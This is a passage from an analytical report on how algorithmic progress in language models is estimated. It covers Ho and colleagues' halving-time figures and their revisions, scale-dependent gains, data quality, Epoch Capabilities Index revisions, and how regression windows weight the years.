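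The two numbers may also measure different things. The Chinchilla law includes an irreducible loss, and its exponents describe only the loss above that floor. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero, so their exponents describe the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. They considered this explanation and gave it little weight because their exponents hardly changed when they estimated the floor in the regression. But the estimated floor was about zero for WikiText-103 and 0.1 for Penn Treebank, so this was a weak test of the effect of a higher floor. For comparison, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* subtracts a floor of 1.9 from the losses in its own experiments, which used a different text collection.

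Whitfill's algebra also suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. In the simplified equation, a regression can get the separate effects of data and time wrong but still estimate their combined effect along the trend correctly. If g is the yearly growth in the log of dataset size, the fitted β_year plus g times the fitted β must equal the true β_year plus g times the true β. The simulation results imply that datasets grew about 2.6× a year, so g is about 0.95. With Ho and colleagues' weights, the combined effect is 0.036 + 0.95 × 0.040, or 0.074 a year. If β were really 0.37, growth in data alone would have contributed 0.35 a year, and the true β_year would have to be about −0.28, meaning that algorithms were rapidly getting worse. The full formula also has a term for parameters, so this check is rough, but it makes a ninefold overstatement from selection alone look unlikely. A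 twofold bias in either direction is easier to defend.

### Gains that grow with compute

Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. They may make the regression misleading about where the gains came from, even if it fits the published models well.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a numerical example in which developers adopt the transformer once and then only add compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 compute levels as at 2018 levels, a regression on dates would yield an estimate of about 39% progress a year, even though no algorithms improved during that period.

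The evidence that real innovations behave this way comes mainly from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In the paper's first version (November 2025), the transformer's measured advantage grew from 6.3× to 26× as compute rose about thirtyfold. Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP and including the other innovations gives a total gain of more than 20,000×.

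A set of smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale the experiments covered. Undoing four of them together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, although the product of their separate effects was 3.55. Similarly, the revised paper measured a gain of 7.9× from the LSTM to a modern transformer, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

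If most of the measured gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale, the rate of progress depends on whether compute is growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the difference from the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, a halving time of about 7 months. For developers who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, a halving time of about 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, so progress was even slower for developers who had already switched.

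The choice of comparison matters just as much. The first version of the paper considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, that differ only in size. The efficiency of this series grows by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at 2× when compared with ordinary transformers.

The weak point is the extrapolation from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Ho writes in the Epoch AI newsletter that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

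The paper's own revision shows the danger of extrapolating. In the second version, which includes larger LSTMs, the two measured gains rose slightly, from 6.3× and 26× to 7.9× and 29×. But the gains extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, fell by about half, from 725× to 352× for the transformer and from 6,930× to 3,360× in total. The share of the logarithmic gain due to the transformer and the better balance of parameters and data changed only from 89% to 88%. So the claim that a few changes account for most of the gain held up better than any estimate of the gain's size.

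The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that researchers have published very little on how to scale LSTMs and that better settings might narrow the gap. Turning off one setting, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

Ho and colleagues' own estimate of the transformer's advantage is much lower than the extrapolated 352×. They added a term to their formula that lowers every transformer's loss by the same proportion. At 10^22 FLOP, this term was worth a factor of 6.6 in compute, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2. The extrapolation may be much too high. But if the transformer's advantage grew with compute, a fixed term would capture only the initial part, and the formula would attribute the rest to the passage of time, which is the misattribution in question.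 The published models do not show which explanation is right.

Scale dependence could also be stronger than the paper assumes. The paper treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× improvement, but Forethought cites two later analyses in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP, so they differ widely on its size.

### Better data

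The formula accounts for the number of tokens but not their quality, so improvements from better data also count as algorithmic progress. This fits the definition used here, but it would be a mistake to read 8.4 months as the pace at which researchers invent better algorithms.

Differences in training data can have a large effect on perplexity. Ho and colleagues cite a reimplementation of a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the data had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. Part of the benefit is specific to this test, because WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect only a few models, such as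 GPT-2, from the time when developers had moved to large general datasets but did not yet routinely include Wikipedia.

In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives a more general reason to suspect that data matters a great deal. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. The two networks do not look different enough to explain that gain. Over the same years, developers went from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho is not fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

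Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that separates the effect of data from that of the model recipe. The experiment trained new models on combinations of published recipes and public text collections, one of each for several years from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the same change in recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

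Changing both at once improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is well short of 44×, the product of the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7), so here too the gains do not multiply. The yearly gain is also far below the 3× usually quoted from Ho and colleagues. Dwarkesh lists several reasons, including the small scale and the choice of benchmarks and recipes. The range given for the yearly gain, 1.49× to 1.65×, covers one standard deviation of the noise in the experiment. The real uncertainty about the recipes is probably larger, according to the post, because they had only limited tuning.

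The experiment is good evidence that data improvements can outweigh changes to the model at a small scale, but it is less clear whether they do in the largest training runs. Dwarkesh suggests that small networks benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while a large network may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helped less as compute grew, and that with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. If so, the data gains from small experiments would not carry over to large models, and the gains from architecture, which seem to grow with scale, might matter more there.

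### What more models would fix

Sampling error falls slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of independent models, so halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many models. The new models would also have to be as informative as the old ones, and those that follow the usual growth in compute add little information. As the weight on time is estimated more precisely and becomes clearly distinguishable from zero, the intervals also become less lopsided and no longer include negative halving times.

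Adding more models to the dataset can also help researchers choose between formulas, but only where the formulas predict different losses. Ho and colleagues' two best formulas had almost identical errors. A larger dataset might have separated them, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the formulas share.

Adding more models to the sample does not reduce selection bias. Whitfill derived the bias for an unlimited sample, so with a correlation of −0.5 the simulated regression would still settle at 93% when the truth was 45%. The interval around 93% would narrow as models were added, making the estimate look more reliable even though it was just as wrong. Whitfill's remedies are experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or some event, perhaps a delayed shipment of chips, that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting its algorithms.

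More observations of the same kind do not solve scale dependence either. As long as the newest models are also the largest, the regression can attribute gains from scale to the passage of time. Training old and new designs across the same wide range of scales, preferably well above 10^18 FLOP, would help. Separating the effects of data and algorithms requires training old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, because token counts don't measure data quality, however many models are in the sample.

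## How the estimates have been revised

A published figure for algorithmic progress can change because researchers correct their data or code, fit a different formula, or measure performance differently, or because progress itself speeds up or slows down. Anyone relying on an old figure needs to know which of these happened. If researchers corrected an error, the old figure was always wrong. If the pace of progress changed, the old figure is still right for the years it covered, and if the performance measure changed, it is still right for the old measure. A new formula may be an improvement or just an alternative. Many revisions combine several of these changes, and researchers do not always say which.

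### Three versions of one estimate

The preprint of March 2024 gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year, the same preferred formula gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The revision raised the estimated efficiency gain from 2.7× to 3.9× per year, or from 20-fold to 60-fold over three years.

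The passage that reports the 6.1-month estimate does not mention the 8.4-month one, so the cause of the change has to be inferred. The formula is the same, and the measure is still perplexity on the same collections. The roughly 231 usable models still date from 2012 to 2023, so faster real-world progress cannot be the cause either. The remaining possibilities are changes in the data, the code or some detail of the fitting.

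Changes in the data are the most likely cause. The halving time for models that matched Megatron-LM also fell between the two versions, from 14.9 to 11.7 months. That estimate uses only the compute and dates of models with similar losses, not a scaling law. Unless Ho and colleagues changed which losses count as similar, the underlying records must have changed.

The errors in predicting held-out models also changed. In the preprint, the preferred formula and its closest alternative had nearly equal errors, 0.0486 and 0.0485. In the conference version, the errors are 0.048 and 0.042, so the alternative's is about an eighth lower. Ho and colleagues still prefer their original formula for its simplicity, which is reasonable, but the statistical case for it is now weaker.

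The abstract shows little of this. It gives a halving time of approximately eight months, which is closer to the median of 7.5 months from pooling several formulas (7.8 in the preprint) than to the preferred estimate of 6.1 months. The extrapolated gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023 also uses the pooled estimate. With a halving time of 6.1 months, it would have been about 210,000×.

The conference version also labels its pooled interval inconsistently. The text has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, while the abstract rounds this to 2 to 22 months and labels it a 90% interval. If 90% is right, 10% of the pooled results lie outside the range rather than 5%, and a 95% interval might run from about 1.3 to 29 months.

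The third version, in a table Ho published in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026, is 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. In a note to the table, Ho writes that Whitfill had found a bug in the code, which "didn't change the numbers very much". Ho also explains that the central estimate is the same as the original, but the interval is wider because it uses updated data.

A halving time of 2 months is 64× a year, and one of 22 months is about 1.5× a year, so the interval in the table looks like the conference abstract's range in different units, with the label changed from 90% to 95%. If so, the conference version already used the updated data, and those data account for only part of the widening. Most of it comes from quoting the interval for the pool of formulas instead of the one for the preferred formula. For the preferred formula, the upper end of the interval was 3.2 times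 the lower end in the preprint and 3.4 times in the conference version. For the pool, this ratio rose from about 12 to 13.

All three versions describe the same years. Fixing the bug had little effect. The fall from 8.4 to 6.1 months probably came from a correction to the data, and the wider interval comes mostly from a change of specification.

### Successors with other measures

Later studies changed the method as well as adding newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaced perplexity with a capability score. The score combines results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The main analysis covers 179 models and uses only data from 2023 onwards, because earlier results are sparse.

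To get from capability to efficiency, the paper uses a straight line:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, and the average is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

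This result is very sensitive to k, which appears in the denominator of an exponent. If Δb stayed at 0.297, the k of 0.20 from Llama 2 would give 4.4× a year, and the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1 would give 12×. But a lower k also raises Δb, because compute then explains less of the improvement, and the full calculation with Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The paper expresses doubt about that figure but says there is no good reason to exclude it.

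Including distilled models lowers the estimate to about 5×. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises it to about 9×.

The paper also estimates k from all models with known compute, regardless of date, which attributes to compute some of the gains from better algorithms. This gives a k of 0.22 and progress of only 2.7× a year among the most capable models, or 3.5× among those with the highest b. A regression that fits compute and date together gives 20× a year, but the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Direct comparisons of models with similar capability give a median of about 10× a year, but they are even less stable. Models with capability scores from 1.3 to 1.6 give 300×, while those from 1.4 to 1.7 give 10×.

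All of these results come from one collection of benchmark scores and one definition of performance. The choice of specification alone can move the estimate from 2.7× to 20×, a wider gap than the one between the old estimate of 3× and the newer one of 10×.

Ho's table lists the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which uses the time horizon of AI agents, as 3× instead of 3.5×. The estimate agrees with the preprint, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have little in common, but the interval is so wide that the agreement could easily be luck.

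| Estimate | Window | Measure of performance | Yearly efficiency factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version, preferred formula | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 3.9× | 2.1× to 12× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version, pooled formulas | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 3.0× | 1.4× to 133× (labelled 95% in the text) |
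| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k from Llama families | 2023–2025 | Capability score | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Same paper, k from all models | 2023–2025 | Capability score | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Same paper, compute and date fitted together | 2023–2025 | Capability score | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper, direct comparisons | 2023–2025 | Capability score | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (full range) |
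| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2018–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | No fixed window | Judgement, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% credible) |

Some of the intervals in the last column reflect sampling error, one is the spread of ten separate results, and the last is a personal judgement. Ho's table also includes an even higher estimate by Aaron Scher, which uses more recent comparisons.

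### Why old scores change in the ECI

Epoch AI now maintains the capability scale from the Rosetta Stone paper as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. Each update can change the scores of old models, which matters for any estimate of progress that uses them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

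C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the formula predicts a score of 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and one with an ECI of 150 about 72%.

A single statistical fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the same table of scores. Suppose new results make ARC-AGI look easier, and its estimated difficulty falls by two points to 143.4. On that score alone, the estimated capability of a model that scored 25% on ARC-AGI would fall from 140 to about 138, although nobody had retested it. The model's results on other benchmarks would dampen the change, but the difficulties of those benchmarks are uncertain too. Epoch AI warns that capability scores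 may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

New benchmarks are a likely source of revisions. They are often so hard at first that nearly every model scores close to zero, which makes their exact difficulty hard to estimate. The Rosetta Stone paper says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. These estimates can be made more precise once later models do well on the benchmarks.

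Scores can also change because of how the scale is defined. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new data change the estimated gap between those two models before the estimates are converted to this scale, every other score has to change to keep those two fixed.

We can roughly measure the revisions by comparing the capability scores in the Rosetta Stone paper with the newer scores that Epoch AI published for the same models with its September 2026 analysis of the frontier trend. The paper lists scores on its original scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Setting those two to 130 and 150 converts the rest to ECI points.

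| Model | Late 2025 (converted) | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 129.0 | 128.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

Some of these changes may come from different reasoning settings, which only the older list specifies. Even so, the largest change in the table equals only about two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The comparison leaves out the weakest models, whose scores are much less certain. For example, the September interval for Llama 2-7B runs from 89 to 105.

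The index has grown considerably since the paper. It now uses 59 benchmarks and includes scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

### The Bayesian method and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Epoch AI also changed how it fits the index. The Rosetta Stone paper used least squares, which finds the single set of values that best reproduces the scores, with a penalty on large values. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI reports the average and a 90% credible interval. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

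The method also treats noise differently, estimating a separate level for each benchmark and assuming that scores vary less near 0% or 100%. A model qualifies only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. The two reference models have no uncertainty because their scores are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new formula cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9% before fitting, a choice that particularly affects the newest models. On ARC-AGI, the curve predicts 99.9% for a model with an ECI of about 178 but 99% for a model at about 167. Lowering a perfect score to 99% instead could therefore pull a model's ECI towards a value about 11 points lower, although its results on other benchmarks would limit the effect. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian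 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the OpenAI model at the top of the index with a score of 166. By November, its score was 169. The model had not changed, so the three extra points cannot represent progress. They could come from additional results for Astra, from new results for other models that changed the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, or from the Bayesian method, which was still new in mid-November. The published scores do not show how much each contributed. Fitting the September data with both methods would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

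A three-point change is not surprising, since the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5 in the September data extends about three points either side of its score of 162.5. But such a change can mislead anyone who combines figures from different dates. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is eight points above Astra's September score but five above its November score.

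### What index revisions do to efficiency estimates

Stretching the whole scale doesn't change an estimate of algorithmic progress, because Δb and k stretch by the same proportion and their ratio stays the same. The estimate can change when some scores move more than others. With the paper's average k, three ECI points correspond to about 2.1 times as much training compute, so if only the newest models gain three points, they seem to have become about twice as efficient.

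Changes at the bottom of the scale also matter, because k comes from older and weaker models. The k of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 implies that the largest model, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and a similar amount of training text, should be about 11 ECI points ahead. In the September 2026 data, it is 13.6 points ahead. For Llama 2, the predicted gap between the largest and smallest models is 11 points, and the gap in the newer data is 15.2. Both comparisons suggest that k should be roughly 20% to 40% higher.

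Even the low end of that range, a 20% rise in k, would cut the estimate from 6× to about 3.3× a year, assuming that frontier training compute grows 5× a year and the frontier's capability rises as fast as before. This calculation is rough because it relies on a few models with wide intervals, and a proper refit would also change the frontier trend. Still, a routine update to the index could roughly halve the efficiency estimate without any new information about training compute.

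### Correction or faster progress?

Ho's best guess is 10× a year, compared with the familiar 3×. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho calls the lower figure too conservative for use in forecasts, but it may still have been right for earlier years. In a footnote, Ho is unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, and thinks progress may have sped up.

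There is little sign that the estimate for 2012 to 2023 was wrong by a factor of three. The central estimates for those years are still between 3× and 4× per year after the code was corrected and the data updated. However, these estimates share a formula, so they could share a bias, and Whitfill's simulation makes a twofold error in the rate of data progress plausible in either direction. Doubling a continuous growth rate squares the yearly factor and halving it takes the square root, so an error of that size would turn 3× into 9× or 1.7×.

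A simpler explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The older one covers only pre-training, while Ho's best guess of 10× a year includes all training. Ho's table lists an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds another 3× a year. Multiplying that by the older 3× gives 9×, even if pre-training progress continued at the same pace and the older figure was correct. Ho does not derive the 10× this way and gives the Anthropic estimate little credence because it came without an explanation. Still, the wider definition could account for most of the gap.

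Post-training gains may also come in large steps. Ho's table includes an estimate that early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, were about 10× as efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A single tenfold step, averaged over a three-year window, multiplies each year's measured progress by about 2.2. Steady progress of 3× a year would then look like 6.5× a year, close to the main Rosetta Stone estimate, although the extra gain would not continue after the step.

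Some of the increase probably reflects faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, which points to better algorithms or data. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and an estimate based only on training compute includes the resulting gains in algorithmic progress.

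The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that the frontier's acceleration began at one company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps because of the same reasoning techniques, rather than the whole field speeding up twice. The acceleration would then be real but would not justify extrapolating further doublings in the rate of improvement.

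Comparisons over long periods do not show whether progress has sped up. Ho points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test despite using the same amount of training compute, which suggests progress of 2× to 5× a year. That range fits both a steady 3× a year and a rate that rose from 3× to 10× a year at the end of 2023, which would average about 4.3× a year between GPT-3's release in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b's.

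A better test would apply one method to both periods. The Rosetta Stone paper comes closest, with a check that adds about 100 scores from before 2023. With those scores included, frontier capability rises by an average of 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55, as one would expect if progress had been slower in the earlier years. But only a handful of models represent those years, and the check does not separate the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms.

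## Which date an estimate describes

Ho and colleagues fitted a single rate of progress to language models published between 2012 and 2023. If the pace changed over those years, the fitted rate averages faster and slower periods and may be far off for some years. Most people who quote the figure in 2026 want to know the pace in 2026. How out of date the figure is depends on how the regression weights the years in its window and how long afterwards people use it.

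### How a fitted line weights the years

Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, argued that the slope of an ordinary fitted line is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring data points. In Yitzhaki's application, a line fitted to household spending against income depends heavily on how high-income groups behave, which may be undesirable in an analysis of welfare. The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis shows release dates. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, gives the general form, in which the weights depend only on how the horizontal values are distributed. The weights are highest at the average of those values and fall to zero at both extremes.

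The following derivation for release dates is this report's own and does not come from any of these papers. It is simplified, and assumes that models are released evenly over a window of W years, that each model's efficiency is known apart from random error, and that the researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency against date.

A pair of models reflects the pace of progress at a moment s, measured in years since the window opened, only if one model came out before s and the other after. The slope of a fitted line is an average of the slopes between all pairs of models, with each pair weighted by the square of the time between them. A pair's slope is its progress divided by its time gap, so the weighted pair contributes its progress multiplied by the gap. The weight on the pace at s is therefore proportional to the sum of the time gaps of all pairs with one model before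 s and one after.

The number of models before s is proportional to s, and the number after it is proportional to W − s. The average gap between an earlier and a later model is W/2 wherever s lies, because the middle of the earlier stretch is at s/2 and the middle of the later one is at (s + W)/2. The weight is therefore proportional to s(W − s), and scaling it so that all the weights add up to one gives

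weight at s = 6s(W − s)/W³

This curve is zero at both ends of the window and peaks in the middle, at 1.5 times the weight in a plain average. The middle half of the window gets 69% of the total weight. Because the curve is symmetrical, if the pace rises or falls steadily, the fitted rate equals the pace at the midpoint. The estimate's reference date is therefore the middle of the window.

The formula also gives the effect of a sudden change. If the pace jumped when a fraction u of the window remained, the new pace gets a weight of

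3u² − 2u³

If the rate of progress jumps one year before the end of the window, the new rate gets about 2% of the weight in a 12-year fit and 16% in a 4-year fit. If progress went from 3× to 10× a year at that point, the 12-year fit would give 3.07× a year and the 4-year fit 3.6×. Both are correct averages, but they are far below the current pace of 10×.

### The midpoint of the 2012–2023 data

With even spacing, the midpoint of a window from the start of 2012 to the end of 2023 is the start of 2018, about a year before GPT-2. The final year gets 2% of the weight, and the final two years together get 7%.

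Ho and colleagues describe their data as relatively sparse before 2017, which makes the reference date later than it would be if the models were evenly spaced. Suppose that a quarter of the models came out in the first five years and three-quarters in the last seven. The average release date would then be the start of 2019, and the weight would peak there. But the few early models are far in time from nearly all the others, and long gaps count heavily, so the weights have a long tail into the early years. If the pace were changing steadily, the fitted rate would equal the pace in about May 2018, earlier than the average release date.

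If only a tenth of the models dated from before 2017, the same calculation would give the start of 2019. If none did, the window would be 2017 to 2023 and its midpoint would be mid-2020. That date is an upper limit because the dataset does contain earlier models. A reasonable reference date is 2018 or early 2019. The sparse early data also raise the weight of the most recent year only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.4% when a quarter of the models are early ones.

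These dates are also approximate because Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress as a ratio of fitted weights, not as the slope of a straight line. The weights on parameters and data are also estimated from the whole window, so both parts of the ratio describe the past.

### What controlling for compute does

The regression also has to control for compute. Kunievsky shows that the coefficient on date is still a weighted average of local slopes when a control is added, provided the average release date varies linearly with that control. The regression then compares models that used the same amount of compute, and gives more weight to groups whose release dates are more spread out.

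Suppose a dataset has two levels of compute and the same number of models at each. Developers released small models throughout 2012–2023 but large ones only from 2020. The small models' release dates span a period three times as long, so their variance is nine times as large, and the small models get 90% of the weight. If the pace changes steadily, the reference date is about May 2018 with the control and about July 2018 without it. The weight on 2023 is close to 3% either way.

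In this example, the control barely changes the date the estimate describes, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on small models. The estimate therefore mainly describes progress at compute levels developers have used for many years, rather than in the largest training runs. If efficiency gains grow with scale, the estimate differs from progress in the largest runs, as well as describing an earlier period.

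The straight-line condition probably does not hold for the real data. In the stylised history that Ho and colleagues present, training compute rises sharply around 2018–2019 and then returns to its earlier growth rate. Kunievsky shows that a bend like this can make the weights add up to less than one, which shrinks the estimate, and can introduce a bias if the outcome is correlated with the departures from the straight line. Part of the fitted rate would then not be an average of past rates, so no reference date would describe that part.

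### The price of a shorter window

A researcher could get a more recent reference date by dropping the older models, but the estimate would be less precise. The standard error of a fitted slope, which measures how much the slope would vary between samples, equals the noise in a single observation divided by the spread of the dates and by the square root of the number of models. With a steady flow of models, both the number of models and the spread of their dates are proportional to the window length W, so the standard error is proportional to W^(−3/2). Halving the window multiplies the standard error by about 2.8. Developers would have to release eight times as many usable models per year for the halved window to give the original precision.

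| Window (years) | Reference date, before the window closes | Weight on the last year | Standard error (12-year window = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 years | 2% | 1 |
| 8 | 4 years | 4% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3 years | 7% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 years | 16% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 50% | 14.7 |

The preprint's 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to between 0.8 and 2.7 halvings a year in the compute needed for a given loss. An interval 2.8 times as wide around the central value of 1.4 would run from about −1.2 to 4.0. Each year, the compute needed would more than double at the low end and fall by a factor of 16 at the high end. An estimate from a six-year window would therefore describe a more useful date but could not establish that there was any progress.

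Dropping older models increases the standard error somewhat less than the formula for a steady flow implies, because recent years contain more models. In the example where a quarter of the models come from before 2017, dropping those models multiplies the standard error by 1.8, while the formula gives 2.2.

Whether Ho and colleagues' twelve-year window was too long depends on how fast the pace of progress changes. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date. Suppose the pace rises each year by 0.1 halvings a year, which would take progress from 2.7× to 5.4× a year over a decade. With the noise implied by the preprint's interval, a window of about 12 years would then give the smallest total error in estimating the pace at the end of the window. If the pace changed five times as fast, the best window would be about six years. This rough calculation suggests that twelve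 years was a sensible choice for a slowly changing field, but nobody knows in advance how fast the pace is changing.

More recent studies use shorter data windows, which make their estimates more current but usually less precise. The main data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* run from 2023 to about October 2025, with a midpoint in the spring of 2024. Even with this short window, the paper finds a fairly precise trend in frontier capability of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). But that trend combines the effects of compute and algorithms, and the estimates are no longer precise when the paper tries to separate the two.

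MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the same problem. It also uses models from 2023 to 2025, and it fits a separate line for each level of capability. A weighted mean of the slopes gives about 60× a year, while their median gives 16×. Both figures have a reference date around the middle of 2024, about six years later than the older estimate's, but they differ by almost a factor of four because of how the slopes are averaged.

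### Delays before and after release

The regression uses publication dates, but the ideas in a model are older than its publication. The transformer dates from 2017, but the earliest modern, decoder-only transformer in Ho and colleagues' data is from 2018. Its developers, Baevski and Auli, first had to adapt the original design.

Some discoveries are also made only once training runs are large enough to make them worthwhile. Developers trained networks that were too large for their data until the Chinchilla paper corrected the balance in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this took years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because the experiments needed to find it were expensive. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of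 PaLM, a large Google model. They think Google probably trained PaLM before the new scaling law was available, and OpenAI probably used the law to train GPT-4.

Developers may release a model months after its training ends. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison, the company wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning adjusting its behaviour after pre-training. GPT-4's pre-training must therefore have ended by about September 2022. A regression that dates the model to March 2023 places its pre-training methods at least half a year too late.

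Delays of this kind distort the estimated rate only when their length changes. If every model came out exactly a year after the discoveries behind it, the estimate would give the right pace of discovery for a date one year earlier. But if the delay shrank from twelve months to six over five years, those five years of releases would contain five and a half years of discoveries, and a true pace of 3× a year would look like 3.3×. If the delay instead grew by six months, the same pace would look like 2.7×.

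Researchers also cannot use a newly released model until they have an estimate of its training compute and enough test results. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, gives 26 September, seven weeks later, as the date of an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so a new release can be missing from the fit until evaluators have tested it on at least four. The newest part of the window is therefore likely to contain few models, which makes the reference date slightly earlier.

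Writing and publication can be quick by comparison. The Rosetta Stone paper was written in October 2025, the starting point of its three-year forecast, and came out at the end of November. Ho and colleagues released their preprint in March 2024, less than three months after their data ended. They presented the paper at a conference on 11 December 2024, still with the same data window.

The estimate was still in use in February 2026. That month, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opened with the eight-month halving time as an example of current claims about algorithmic progress, although it went on to dispute the figure. The Epoch AI newsletter listed 3× a year from the same study. Assuming evenly spaced models, the lag for a reader in February 2026 adds up as follows.

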